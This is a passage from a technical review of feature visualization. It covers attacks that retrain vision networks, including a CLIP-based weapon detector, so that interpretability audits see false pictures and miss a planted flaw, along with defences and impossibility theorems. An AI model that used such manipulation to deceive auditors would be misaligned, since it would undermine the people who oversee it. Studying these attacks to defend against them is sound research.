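In ResNet-50, training harder towards the false picture increased the resemblance only up to 0.72, by which point accuracy had already dropped to 71.5 percent. Beyond that, the resemblance declined as accuracy collapsed. Natural photographs worked better as the false picture than a plain colour or a sketch. For the gondola unit, the most successful picture was a bird on water with an outline like a gondola's, perhaps because the unit already responded to that shape. A manipulator who wants to keep the network accurate therefore has a limited choice of false pictures.

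Bareeva and colleagues compared 16 versions of one network design on small photographs and found that larger networks were easier to manipulate. The narrowest and shallowest lost 51 percentage points of accuracy, while the widest lost between 2 and 5, and their visualizations closely matched the chosen picture. Bareeva and colleagues think larger networks have more capacity to memorize the picture. If this holds for other designs, manipulation will become easier as networks grow.

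#### A hidden flaw in a weapon detector

Bareeva and colleagues used CLIP ViT-L/14, the largest network in their study, for a hypothetical audit. They trained a weapon detector on top of it with deliberately wrong labels, so that the detector classified assault rifles as harmless. They then found the direction in the network that corresponds to assault rifles by comparing the network's activations for photographs of rifles with those for random photographs. An auditor who visualized this direction in the original network would see a rifle. The auditor could then trace the direction's influence on the decision and discover that the detector treats rifles as evidence against a weapon.

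After the manipulation, the visualization showed a gentoo penguin. Its resemblance to the chosen photograph rose from 0.60 to 0.88, the best match on a large network. The detector still classified every assault rifle as harmless, and its recognition of other weapons fell only from 99.3 to 98.0 percent. The direction still separated rifles perfectly from other photographs, but its score for penguins rose from 0.50 to 0.62, so the manipulation had also made it respond slightly to real penguins.

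#### Recovering what the unit responds to

Bareeva and colleagues recommend checking the photographs that activate the unit most. This should work because the manipulation keeps the unit's activations for photographs nearly fixed. When they compared the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation, about 91 were the same for the rifle direction and about 72 for the wolf-spider unit (Jaccard similarities of 0.84 and 0.56). No penguin appeared in the top 100 for the rifle direction, but one Dalmatian appeared for the wolf-spider unit, in first place.

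Someone who looked only at the single strongest photograph would have taken it as confirming the false picture. In some of the other networks, the manipulation changed the top photographs considerably, but the researchers report that sampling more widely from the top of the ranking often recovered the original concept. They caution that this check relies on labelled test data and may work less well on unfamiliar images. An auditor whose photographs included no rifles could not find the rifle direction this way.

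### Changing the top photographs

The check with top photographs assumes that the manipulator has not changed which photographs rank highest. Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, showed that retraining can change these too. They worked mostly with AlexNet and altered every channel of a layer at once. In one version, they pushed the original photographs out of the top ranks. In another, they moved photographs of goldfish into the top ranks of every channel.

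Before retraining, one channel in the last convolutional layer responded most to terriers, but after it, the channel's top photographs showed barrels and a saltshaker. Another channel's top photographs changed from peacocks to green snakes, a tree frog and a police van. AlexNet's accuracy fell from 56.5 to about 56.2 percent. The top photographs changed much less in the first two layers, which respond to simple patterns such as edges and colours.

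A manipulator could also cheat by moving the unit's old behaviour to a neighbouring channel, so that an inspector would find the same pictures in a different order. Nanfack and colleagues checked for this and found little sign of it.

#### How much of the unit's behaviour changed

Accuracy reveals little about whether a single unit still works as before. When the researchers deleted one channel completely, the network lost only 0.2 points. They therefore ranked a large set of photographs by activation before and after the manipulation, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's rank correlation:

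τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, the share of pairs that keep their order is (1 + τ)/2. In the last convolutional layer, the average τ was 0.530 after the manipulation that pushed out the old top photographs, so about 76 percent of pairs kept their order. For the goldfish manipulation, τ was 0.654, or about 83 percent. Retraining without manipulation gave 0.969, so the changes came from the manipulation and not from retraining itself.

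The goldfish channels therefore still rank most photographs roughly as they did before, but someone who saw only their top photographs would think they detect something entirely different. Photographs from the middle of the activation range would correct this impression, as they do for the Monarch unit that Gale and colleagues examined.

#### The visualization stayed the same

In the preprint of the paper, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) also found that the synthetic images hardly changed, even when the top photographs had changed completely. One channel's visualization still suggested cats, although most of its top photographs now showed goldfish. Here the synthetic image was the better guide to the unit's earlier behaviour. The researchers caution that this doesn't show that synthetic images are more robust, because they had not tried to change those images.

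### Changing both together

In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024) then changed the top photographs and the synthetic images at the same time. Almost all the synthetic images in a layer came to show the same pattern, which resembled the pictures the researchers had chosen. Accuracy fell by less than one point for AlexNet, from 80.3 to 79.6 percent for ResNet-50, and hardly at all for ResNet-152.

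But retraining did not always preserve the units' behaviour. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, τ was 0.746, so about 87 percent of pairs of photographs kept their order. In the layer before it, τ was −0.276, and in an early layer of ResNet-50 it was −0.377, which means that most pairs switched order. The units in these two layers responded to photographs quite differently after retraining, so their new pictures may be partly accurate. Only the result for AlexNet's last convolutional layer is clearly a case of false pictures for units that behave largely as they did before.

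Bareeva and colleagues make a similar objection, and they also tried the method on ResNet-50's wolf-spider unit. Accuracy dropped to 69.0 or 58.5 percent, depending on the setting, and the visualization came no closer to the chosen Dalmatian. This is weak evidence about how well the method works elsewhere, because they were testing a rival method and applied it to a class unit, whereas its inventors had used an early layer.

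#### Undoing the change by removing weights

Nanfack and colleagues also found a way to undo their manipulation. They estimated how much each small group of weights contributed to a unit's activation and kept only the most important groups. When they kept about 30 percent of the weights, the altered unit's original visualization returned. They concluded that the manipulation makes only a minor addition to the network, which can be removed by removing the less important weights.

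The researchers illustrated the recovery on two AlexNet units and did not try it on pictures made by other methods. Another manipulation in the paper changed which weights the procedure selects, but it was meant to preserve the unit's own picture, so it doesn't show that a false picture can survive the removal of weights. The researchers leave defences to future work.

### Which evidence survives which manipulation

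The table compares manipulations that added parts to the network with those that only retrained it. "Range of activations" refers to how a unit responds to photographs in general, including those that activate it much less than its top photographs.

| Manipulation | Synthetic image | Top photographs | Range of activations | Synthetic images from other starting points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling circuit | false | nearly unchanged | nearly unchanged | false from noise |
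| Silent units | false | unchanged | unchanged | false, even from a photograph |
| Gradient Slingshots | false | mostly unchanged | still separates the class | false in repeated runs from noise |
| Top photographs replaced | nearly unchanged | false | partly changed | no figures |
| Both replaced | false | false | kept in one layer, changed in others | no figures |

Repeating the visualization is the weakest check. Bareeva and colleagues made 100 visualizations of the altered wolf-spider unit, and these were about as consistent as those of the original unit, because every search started in the region the manipulation covers. A search that started far from that region might avoid the manipulation, but they started theirs only from noise. Switching to Fel and colleagues' newer method didn't help either. On the altered vision transformer, its pictures still suggested sea lions rather than broccoli.

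Comparing the synthetic image with the top photographs exposes the first four manipulations in the table, because one of the two still reflects the unit's original behaviour. An inspector can't tell from the comparison which one to believe, and the two can also disagree in an untampered unit that responds to several things. The comparison fails when both are false. If all the units in a layer showed the same picture, the layer would still look suspicious, but altering a single unit would not leave this sign.

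Photographs from the whole range of activations are harder to falsify because they show directly how the unit responds. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, they would reveal much of the original behaviour, even though both kinds of top image are false there. If retraining has changed the ranking, they would correctly show that the unit now does something else. The inspector still needs photographs that contain whatever the unit detects.

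Even this check can miss a problem in the network. Nanfack and colleagues retrained AlexNet so that 200 units associated with people responded more similarly to photographs of men and women. The difference shrank across the whole range of activations, and one unit's top 30 photographs became almost twice as balanced. But the network's decisions remained biased. The gap between how often it recognized male and female baseball players was 76.9 percentage points before the retraining and 73.1 after. Someone inspecting these units would have seen a real improvement and could have wrongly concluded that the network was fairer. Measuring the network's answers separately for men and women would have exposed the bias, but this requires labelled photographs, which the researchers assumed the inspector didn't have.

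## Whether unaltered networks process visualizations like natural images

Even researchers who trust a network's source need to know whether the network responds to visualizations much as it does to photographs. Geirhos and colleagues designed a test for this, inspired by their fooling circuit, which uses different units for photographs and optimized images.

Photographs of cats get a high score from a network's "cat" class unit by activating certain units in earlier layers, such as units for paws or fur. If a feature visualization made for the "cat" unit explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units when fed back into the network. If it activates other units instead, it reaches a high score in a way that photographs don't. Geirhos and colleagues call this comparison a sanity check. Failing it is a reason to distrust a visualization method, but a method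 that passes may still be unreliable.

### The measurement

Geirhos and colleagues tested class units of InceptionV1. In every layer, they compared the activations for three kinds of image pairs:

- two photographs of the same class;
- two photographs of different classes;
- a visualization of a class and a photograph of that class.

They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation. A program ranks all the values in the layer from lowest to highest, separately for each image, and compares the two rankings. If there are no ties,

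ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of values and dᵢ is the difference between value i's ranks for the two images. The result is 1 if the order is the same, −1 if it is reversed, and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Because only the order counts, it makes no difference if one image activates the whole layer ten times as strongly as the other.

Even unrelated photographs have somewhat similar activations, so the raw correlation is hard to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it in each layer:

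score = (ρ_vis − ρ_diff) / (ρ_same − ρ_diff)

Here ρ_vis is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of their class, and ρ_same and ρ_diff are the averages for photographs of the same class and of different classes. If these were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.1. A score of 1 means the visualizations are as close to photographs of their class as those photographs are to each other, and 0 means they are no closer than photographs of other classes are.

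Geirhos and colleagues compared only a sample of image pairs, because comparing all the validation photographs of different classes would have taken about 1,800 years. InceptionV1 has 138 layers and sublayers, and computing one correlation in the largest takes about a third of a second. The researchers drew 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each, and left out photographs that the network had misclassified. By the sampling rates they give, each layer's averages use at most about 1,200 pairs of each kind. That is enough for a stable average, but the pairs come from only 1 percent of the class units.

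### Results for InceptionV1

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, where a visualization of a cat was about as close to photographs of cats as photographs of airplanes or pizzas were. It rose in the last third. The result was the same with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of activations, and with Pearson correlation, which measures how close their relationship is to a straight line.

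The scores are less certain for layers where photographs of the same class are hardly more alike than photographs of different classes, because the denominator is tiny. Geirhos and colleagues dropped the few layers where it was below 0.01, but just above that limit, a change of 0.005 in the raw correlation would move the score by half the scale. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighbouring layers, so it doesn't show exactly where the similarity begins to rise.

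Geirhos and colleagues accept that a low score in the first layers isn't much of a problem, since a visualization can have different edges and colours from a photograph and still show the right object. They object to the low scores in the middle and later layers, because Olah and colleagues describe those layers as responding to object parts and complex concepts, which a visualization of a cat should share with photographs of cats.

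The rise in similarity over the last third of the network is weak evidence that it processes visualizations like natural images. Activation maximization increases the class unit's activation, so activations in the layers just below must become more like those for a photograph of the class. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers can result from different paths, as in the fooling circuit.

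*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the test with Pearson correlation, using 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 random classes. In most layers, conventional visualizations again correlated less with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the ten classes in the original sample.

### Do different activations mean different pathways?

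Geirhos and colleagues concluded that "feature visualization does not explain how neural networks process natural images", which goes beyond what they measured. They define a path as the part of the network leading from the input to a particular unit, and show that rank correlation would measure the overlap between two paths if every unit on a path counted as 1 and every other unit as 0. But their experiment used the activations of all units in a layer, including those with little or no influence on the class unit.

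For example, suppose a layer has four units, and the cat unit in the next layer receives input only from the units for ears and fur.

| Unit | Cat in a field | Visualization of "cat" | Tractor in a field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Fur | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Grass | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Sky | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The cat photograph and the visualization both activate the cat unit through ears and fur, so they use the same path. Yet their rank correlation is −0.6, while the correlation between the cat and the tractor is 1. The example is deliberately extreme, and real layers have far more units, but it shows that two images can share a path even when their whole-layer similarity is low.

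*VITAL* gives a real example of a unit that is active without contributing to a later unit's activation. The researchers took an image chosen for a unit that detects ears and looked at two units in an earlier part of the network. One was active on the ears and the other on the background, but only the first contributed to the ear detector, according to a method that traces a unit's activation back through the network.

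The rescaled score also depends on what photographs of a class have in common besides the object. If most cows in the dataset stand on grass, units for grass make cow photographs resemble each other. A visualization that left out the grass, as Olah and colleagues say optimized images should, would therefore score lower. This effect is unlikely to explain scores near 0 in so many layers, since cows should also share legs, horns and fur.

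Position may lower the score too. The largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels × 112 × 112 positions), so the comparison treats each position in a channel as separate. Photographs tend to have the object near the middle, while visualizations often repeat the same pattern all over the image, so a visualization could activate the same channels as a photograph but in different places. Averaging each channel over its positions first would show how much of the difference comes from the layout. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation have the same weakness if they use the same values, so their agreement with the rank correlation doesn't rule out an effect of position.

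The low scores are good evidence that the network's state differs greatly for visualizations and photographs, but weaker evidence that the class unit gets its input from different units. Researchers could test that directly by weighting each activation according to its contribution to the class unit, or by disabling the units that matter most for photographs of cats and checking whether the visualization's cat score also falls.

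### Is the cause just that the images are unusual?

A reviewer of the paper asked whether visualizations might fail simply because they differ from the images the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues tested this by recalculating both photograph baselines within ImageNet-V2, which contains new photographs of familiar classes, and within NINCO, which contains unfamiliar objects. If unfamiliarity alone made a network's responses less alike, its responses to photographs of the same class should be less similar in these datasets, and the visualizations should look better by comparison.

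In both datasets, the networks still processed two photographs of the same class much more similarly than a visualization and an ImageNet photograph of the same class, except in the last few layers. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that either unfamiliarity plays no role or visualizations are much further from the training images than NINCO images are.

The second possibility seems quite likely. NINCO's objects are new to the network, but its images are still photographs, with ordinary colours and textures. Even the fooling circuit's small detector could easily tell optimized images from photographs. The control also compares NINCO photographs with each other, while the main test compares visualizations with photographs. The network can process two unfamiliar photographs alike even if it processes both very differently from ImageNet photographs. The matching comparison for visualizations would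 be between two visualizations of the same class, which could well be very similar.

The results in *VITAL* suggest that visualizations have a lot in common with each other, whatever their class. The researchers drew a two-dimensional map of a late layer's activations for five dog breeds. The photographs formed five separate clusters, but visualizations made with the standard method landed together at a single point, away from the photographs. Maps of this kind distort distances, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the map is right, much of the difference between visualizations and photographs does not depend on class. Researchers could remove this shared part by comparing how a breed's visualization differs from the average visualization with how a photograph of that breed differs from the average photograph.

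Knowing whether a visualization's strangeness caused the failure helps with repairing the method, but does little for someone using the visualization as an explanation, because the network processes it differently either way. If the strangeness is to blame, more natural images might solve the problem. The results of *Feature Accentuation* are consistent with this. Its method starts from a photograph and raises the activation while keeping the image close to the original, and the resulting images passed the test. Without that restriction, the images drifted away from photographs, towards something like ordinary visualizations, both in appearance and in how the network processed them.

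### Other networks and hidden units

Both measurements of pathway similarity used InceptionV1. Geirhos and colleagues say that the results might look different for other networks, and there is only indirect evidence about this. *VITAL* reports how often five networks assigned standard class visualizations to the right class:

| Network | Standard visualizations assigned to the right class |
|---|---|
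| ConvNeXt-base | 60.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 25.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 21.3% |
| ViT-L/32 | 17.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 15.5% |

In four of the five networks, most images optimized to raise a class's score were not recognized as that class. Raising one score can raise others even more, so this can happen even when the optimization works. The result suggests that visualizations can differ from photographs right up to the last layer. However, the researchers ran the standard method as a baseline for their own, and its results depended heavily on the settings. At a higher image resolution, the figure for ResNet-50 was only 3.4 percent.

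It's also unclear whether the result for class units applies to hidden units, which are the focus of most feature visualization research. Similarity rose in the last third of InceptionV1, perhaps because late layers respond to visualizations and photographs more similarly in general. Low similarity would then be a serious problem for hidden units in the middle of the network. Similarity might instead have risen because those layers are close to the unit being optimized. If so, the layers just below a hidden unit should also process its visualization more like a photograph. Data from class units alone can't distinguish these explanations.

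Testing hidden units is harder because they have no labelled class. Researchers could instead use the photographs that activate a unit most. This would work for a unit that responds to one thing, but a polysemantic unit's top photographs can show both cats' faces and car bodies. Such photographs might be hardly more alike than random ones, which would make the rescaled score unstable.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that differences in how networks process natural and synthetic images might explain why people in the forced-choice experiments predicted activations better from natural exemplars than from synthetic ones. This is plausible, but those experiments used hidden units, so the explanation assumes that the processing result also holds for such units. Participants' success with synthetic images also suggests that a picture can visibly resemble strongly activating photographs even if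 it produces very different activations in most layers.

### What passing the check shows

Geirhos and colleagues point out that natural exemplars pass the check by definition, because the network processes them like other photographs. But they can still mislead, as the top photographs for the Monarch unit do. The goldfish photographs that Nanfack and colleagues moved into the top ranks of AlexNet's channels would pass too.

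A synthetic image can pass the test and still mislead viewers about what activates a unit. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, all the cows in the training data stand on grass, and a unit responds only to the grass. A visualization showing a realistic cow on grass would pass, and a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit detects cows. Together, this and the earlier example show that including an irrelevant feature of the photographs can raise the score and omitting it can lower the score.

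The images in *Feature Accentuation* did better than pass. Their activations correlated more strongly with those of photographs of the class than the photographs' activations did with each other, and the researchers call the images "super-natural". Geirhos and colleagues had described the similarity between photographs of one class as an upper bound, but a simple model shows why an image can exceed it. Suppose a photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern shared by the whole class and an unrelated individual part, and the shared pattern accounts for a share r of the variance. Then

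correlation between two photographs = r

correlation between the shared pattern and a photograph = √r

If two photographs have a correlation r of 0.36, an image that produced only their shared pattern would have a correlation of 0.6 with each. A score above 1 therefore means an image is typical of its class, which is different from showing what the class unit responds to.

The method also started with an advantage, because each image began as a photograph of the right class, which should score about 1 before any change. The optimization then penalized differences from that photograph in one of the network's earlier layers. The researchers excluded comparisons between an image and its own starting photograph, which would have raised the score trivially, but an image that hardly changed would still resemble other photographs of the class. When they made the penalty very strong, scores remained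 excellent in early layers but fell in later ones. A moderate penalty worked best overall. They caution that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations.

They also tested only photographs pushed towards their own class. When they pushed a photograph of an iguana towards "school bus", one of the classes it activated least, it gained features of a school bus. They warn that a viewer could wrongly infer that the network had detected something like a school bus in the original photograph.

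## What the maximum of a function can tell about the function

The sanity check covered one visualization method on one network, so a better method might still pass it in every layer. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also proved that no method that shows what activates a unit most can guarantee correct predictions about the unit unless the user already knows a lot about it.

### A unit as a function

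In the theory, a unit is a function f that takes an image and returns a number between 0 and 1. The image's pixel values also lie between 0 and 1. The visualization of a unit has four parts:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_max is an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible, x_min is one that activates it as weakly as possible, and f_max and f_min are the activations for these images.

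This definition gives the user more information than feature visualization usually does. Activation maximization may miss the highest point, and people looking at the pictures usually don't see the activations. The theorems assume the user has both, so they would still apply with a better optimizer.

A decoder is any rule that turns these four parts into a prediction for every image, whether a person or a program applies it. The rule can draw on general beliefs about networks, such as the belief that units detect parts of objects. But if two units have the same visualization, it has to make the same predictions for both. Geirhos and colleagues judge a decoder D by its largest error over all possible images:

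‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ = the largest value of |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)| over all images x

### No decoder is guaranteed to beat the midpoint

A user can always limit the error by predicting the midpoint between f_min and f_max for every image. Proposition 1 in the paper states that this decoder satisfies

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

If a unit's activations range from 0 to 1, the user can always answer 0.5 and never be wrong by more than 0.5, without using the two images.

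Theorem 1 shows that no decoder can guarantee an error below half the range. For any decoder and any unit f, some unit f′ of the same kind has the same visualization as f, but the decoder's error for f′ is at least that large. The theorem covers arbitrary functions, neural networks, piecewise affine functions (made of straight pieces) and monotonic functions (which only rise or only fall as the inputs increase).

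The proof needs only two functions of a single input x. Suppose both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1:

- f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises in a straight line to 1.
- f₂ rises in a straight line to 1 at x = 0.5 and then stays there.

At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1. A decoder that predicts 0.5 there is wrong by 0.5 for both functions, and any other prediction is wrong by more than 0.5 for one of them. More generally, if two functions have the same visualization but differ by Δ for some image, every decoder is wrong by at least Δ/2 for one of them. The other impossibility proofs also use two such functions.

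The functions f₁ and f₂ have flat stretches, so f₁ reaches its minimum at many points, and a visualization could have shown a different one of them. Tilting the flat stretches slightly removes this ambiguity. If f₁ rises to 0.01 at x = 0.5 and f₂ rises to 0.99, each has only one minimum and one maximum, and the functions still differ by 0.98 at x = 0.5.

The error can be large on average, not just on a single strange image. If f₁ stays at 0 until x = 0.99 and f₂ reaches 1 by x = 0.01, they differ by 1 for 98 percent of inputs, and every decoder has an average error of nearly 0.5 for at least one of them.

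The theorem by Geirhos and colleagues also covers networks trained to fit their data as well as possible, whatever the data are. In the proof, f₁ and f₂ each perfectly fit a different dataset. A user who knows that a network was trained on ImageNet knows more than the theorem assumes, and the theorem does not settle whether this knowledge would help.

Theorem 2 is about the easier task of predicting whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. No decoder can guarantee a right answer, because at x = 0.5 one of the same two functions is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum. The paper's main text states this theorem with a norm that averages over images, but the proof only shows that the decoder is wrong for at least one image.

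### What the user would have to know

The theorems give the following answers for different kinds of prior knowledge:

| What the user knows about the unit | Can a decoder always predict the activation? | Can it always tell which extreme is nearer? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No | No |
| It is the best fit to some dataset | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine or monotonic | No | No |
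| It is convex | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known limit L | No | Only if L is small |
| It is affine, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

A convex function never rises above the straight line between two points on its graph, which rules out f₂. Geirhos and colleagues prove that the error for convex functions can still reach a quarter of the range. They compare the straight line from minimum to maximum with a function that stays at the minimum for the first half of the interval. At x = 0.5, the two functions equal 0.5 and 0, so any single prediction is off by at least 0.25 for one of them.

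Convexity helps less than this bound suggests. If the second function stays at 0 until x = 0.99, it differs from the first by 0.99 at that point, so every decoder is wrong by at least 0.495 for one of them.

A limit on how fast the unit can change is more useful. The limit L, known as a Lipschitz constant, means that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · (the largest difference between x and x′ in any one pixel value)

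Suppose again that the minimum is 0 at x = 0 and the maximum is 1 at x = 1. If L is 1, the function must be a straight line, so the user can predict it exactly. If L is 1.2, the activation at x = 0.5 must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and a decoder that picks the middle of the possible values is never wrong by more than 0.1. If L is 2 or more, f₁ and f₂ are both possible, and predicting the midpoint again gives the best guarantee.

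Image classifiers are probably far above this level. If changing every pixel by at most 4/255 can move a unit's activation across its whole range, L is at least about 64 times that range. Adversarially robust training makes such jumps harder, but the robust ResNet-50 in the fooling experiments had learned to withstand only changes of up to that size. If L were less than twice the range, even changing every pixel by half the full brightness scale could not move the activation from one extreme to the other.

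### Two functions with the same extremes

An affine function is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. With one input its graph is a straight line, which the minimum and maximum determine completely. Two inputs are enough to break this. Take an image with only two pixels, whose brightness is a and b, and the two units

f = −0.1a + 0.9b + 0.1

g = −0.9a + 0.1b + 0.9

| a | b | f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
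| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Both units have a minimum of 0 at (1, 0) and a maximum of 1 at (0, 1), so their visualizations are identical. But f depends mainly on the second pixel and g mainly on the first. For an all-white image, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1.

The image that maximizes an affine unit with 150,000 inputs sets every input with a positive weight to full brightness and every input with a negative weight to zero, even if the weight is tiny. The image shows whether each input raises or lowers the activation, but not by how much. Everything in it is a cause of the activation, as Olah and colleagues claimed for optimized images, but a viewer can't tell the important causes from the trivial ones.

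The two units belong to a larger family:

−c·a + (1 − c)·b + c, for any c between 0 and 1

Every function in the family has the same maximum and minimum. The activation is c for an all-black image and 1 − c for an all-white one, and the visualization gives no information about c.

A user cannot always recover a two-input affine function exactly from its extremes when one of them is the all-black image, although Geirhos and colleagues write that this is possible. For example, 0.1a + 0.9b and 0.9a + 0.1b both have their minimum of 0 for black and their maximum of 1 for white, but at (1, 0) the first gives 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. The paper's theorem still holds, and its extremes fail to determine a function in more cases than the paper suggests.

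The result for affine units depends on how the method limits the image. If the method fixes the overall size of the pixel values, as Erhan and colleagues did, the image that activates the unit most is proportional to the weights, so it would show that b matters nine times as much as a to f. Geirhos and colleagues accept that regularization could make affine units predictable in this way.

Changing the method doesn't remove the problem for more complicated units, because two functions can agree on whatever images the method returns and differ elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this also applies to natural exemplars, since two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and differ even close to them. The theorems therefore can't explain why people did better with photographs than with synthetic images.

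### Why people can still succeed

People chose the right photograph 82 percent of the time with synthetic references. Geirhos and colleagues argue that this is consistent with the theorems, which only rule out a guarantee of success. A person's way of reading the pictures may happen to suit one unit, but someone who does well above chance on that unit would do well below chance on some other unit with the same visualization.

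A person who sees a dark first pixel and a bright second one in the visualization of a two-pixel unit might guess that a white image activates the unit more than a black one. The guess is right for f and wrong for g. If units like f and units like g were equally common, the person would be right half the time.

The reply is correct, but it means that the practical value of feature visualization depends on which units training produces, and the theorems don't address that. In the experiments, people did well above chance even on randomly chosen units of InceptionV1, so units that behave as people guess must be more common there than units that don't.

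Geirhos and colleagues add that an observer currently has no way to know in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. This seems right for a single unit, but researchers can test a random sample of a network's units to estimate how often people's predictions will be correct across the whole network. The estimate holds only for that network and for similar photographs. When the task used less extreme photographs, synthetic images hardly helped people, as one would expect from the theorems.

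The theorems also require correct predictions for every possible image, and most possible images are irrelevant noise. Requiring correct predictions only for photographs wouldn't help, because a sufficiently large network can produce almost any pattern of activations on a set of photographs while keeping the same maximum elsewhere. The fooling circuit works this way. A guarantee would need some restriction on the functions that training can produce.

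### Would training produce such functions?

Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are very simple functions, not convoluted cases that training would never reach, and that each one extends to a large family. But a simple function can still be rare among trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that how likely the counterexamples are in ordinary networks may depend on the training data, and that finding out would require solving large open problems in learning theory.

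The units f and g suggest one way that ordinary training could produce such a pair. Suppose that in every training image, the first pixel is dark exactly to the extent that the second is bright, so a = 1 − b. Substituting this into the two formulas gives

f = −0.1(1 − b) + 0.9b + 0.1 = b

g = −0.9(1 − b) + 0.1b + 0.9 = b

The two units give the same output on all the training data, so the data can't determine which of them the network learns. The same could happen with cows and grass if every cow in the dataset stands on grass. One network might rely mainly on the cow and another mainly on the grass, and visualizations of both networks could show a cow and grass together.

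In this situation, the visualization is a good guide to photographs like those in the training set, whichever function the network learned. It fails when the correlation breaks, as in a photograph of a cow on a beach.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for methods that rank a model's input features by importance. When features are correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete all at once. Averaging over many models partly solves this, but it doesn't help explain one particular network.

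Researchers can also check visualizations against answers already known from other evidence. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied the technique to a model that predicts brain activity. For a region known to respond to faces, repeated runs produced face-like pictures, which suggests that a maximum can be informative in practice. But the picture with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing a representative picture by eye from several runs, which is risky when nobody knows what the picture should show. It also warns that such extreme pictures may reflect quirks of the model rather than what the brain region encodes.

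### Are more linear units easier to understand?

Geirhos and colleagues inferred from their theory that simpler units should be easier to understand from a visualization. They tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using the human scores from the nine-network study. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that activate it strongly and optimized each for 512 steps to raise the activation further.

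They measured how much the path bends by recording the direction of the gradient at each step and calculating the angle between successive directions. If a unit were affine, the gradient would always point the same way and the angle would be zero. Units with smaller angles at the beginning of the path had higher human scores (Spearman's r = −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation was weaker when they included all 512 steps.

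They also tried a global measure, the average distance of the path from a straight line between its first and last images, divided by the length of that line. The measure did not correlate with the human scores (r = 0.02, p = 0.86).

They describe the evidence as very preliminary. A correlation of −0.36 means that the angle accounts for about 13 percent of the variation in the units' ranks. They also calculated the correlation for many path lengths and highlighted the beginning of the path, where it was strongest, so the p-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is. Repeating the analysis on a new set of units would show whether the correlation holds.

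The connection to the theorems is also loose, because they give no guarantee for affine units with several inputs, even though these units match the test's ideal of simplicity. The correlation might instead arise because people generalize more easily from one image to another when a unit responds smoothly around its top photographs. If the result holds up, researchers could train networks to be more linear and test whether people understand them better.

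### The same problem for saliency maps

Saliency maps are a kind of feature attribution, a family of methods that score each input feature's contribution to one decision. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some of the most popular of these methods can do no better than guessing. Blair Bilodeau also proved the theorems about feature visualization, so the two sets of results share much of their approach.

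Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the example and its average output for a set of baseline examples. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

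The user wants to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the example, such as whether raising a feature increases or decreases the output. For any rule based on these scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability that the user accepts the first description, taken over all models that fit it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability that the user rejects the first description, taken over all models that fit the second. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and the theorem shows that no rule based on the scores guarantees a better trade-off.

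A model with one feature shows why. Suppose the model outputs 0.6 for the example, where the feature is 1, and 0.2 for the baseline, where it is 0. Completeness fixes the score at 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, whether the output is rising or falling as the feature passes 1. As with f₁ and f₂, two models can have the same explanation but differ in the respect the user cares about.

#### Results on average

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove a result about the average case, which Geirhos and colleagues do not. They show that for models of the form a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the score at x = 1 has a different sign from the model's slope at that point between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

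For example, let n be 2 and suppose the baseline values average 0 and their squares average 0.75. If a is 1, the output at x = 1 is 0 and the average baseline output is 0.75, so the score is −0.75. Yet the slope is +1, so raising the feature would raise the output. The score has the wrong sign for every a between 0.5 and 4, which is about 31 percent of draws. The general result holds only if the baseline averages about zero, a condition missing from the printed statement.

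This shows that a method can fail often even among very simple models. However, the researchers chose the normal distribution of a, and it doesn't describe what training produces, so they also tested trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods, including the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

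The image results are less informative about saliency maps as people use them, because each feature in these tests was a single pixel and people look at whole regions of a map. Still, the experiments use ordinary training, and none of the works discussed here includes a comparable test of the two-function argument for units.

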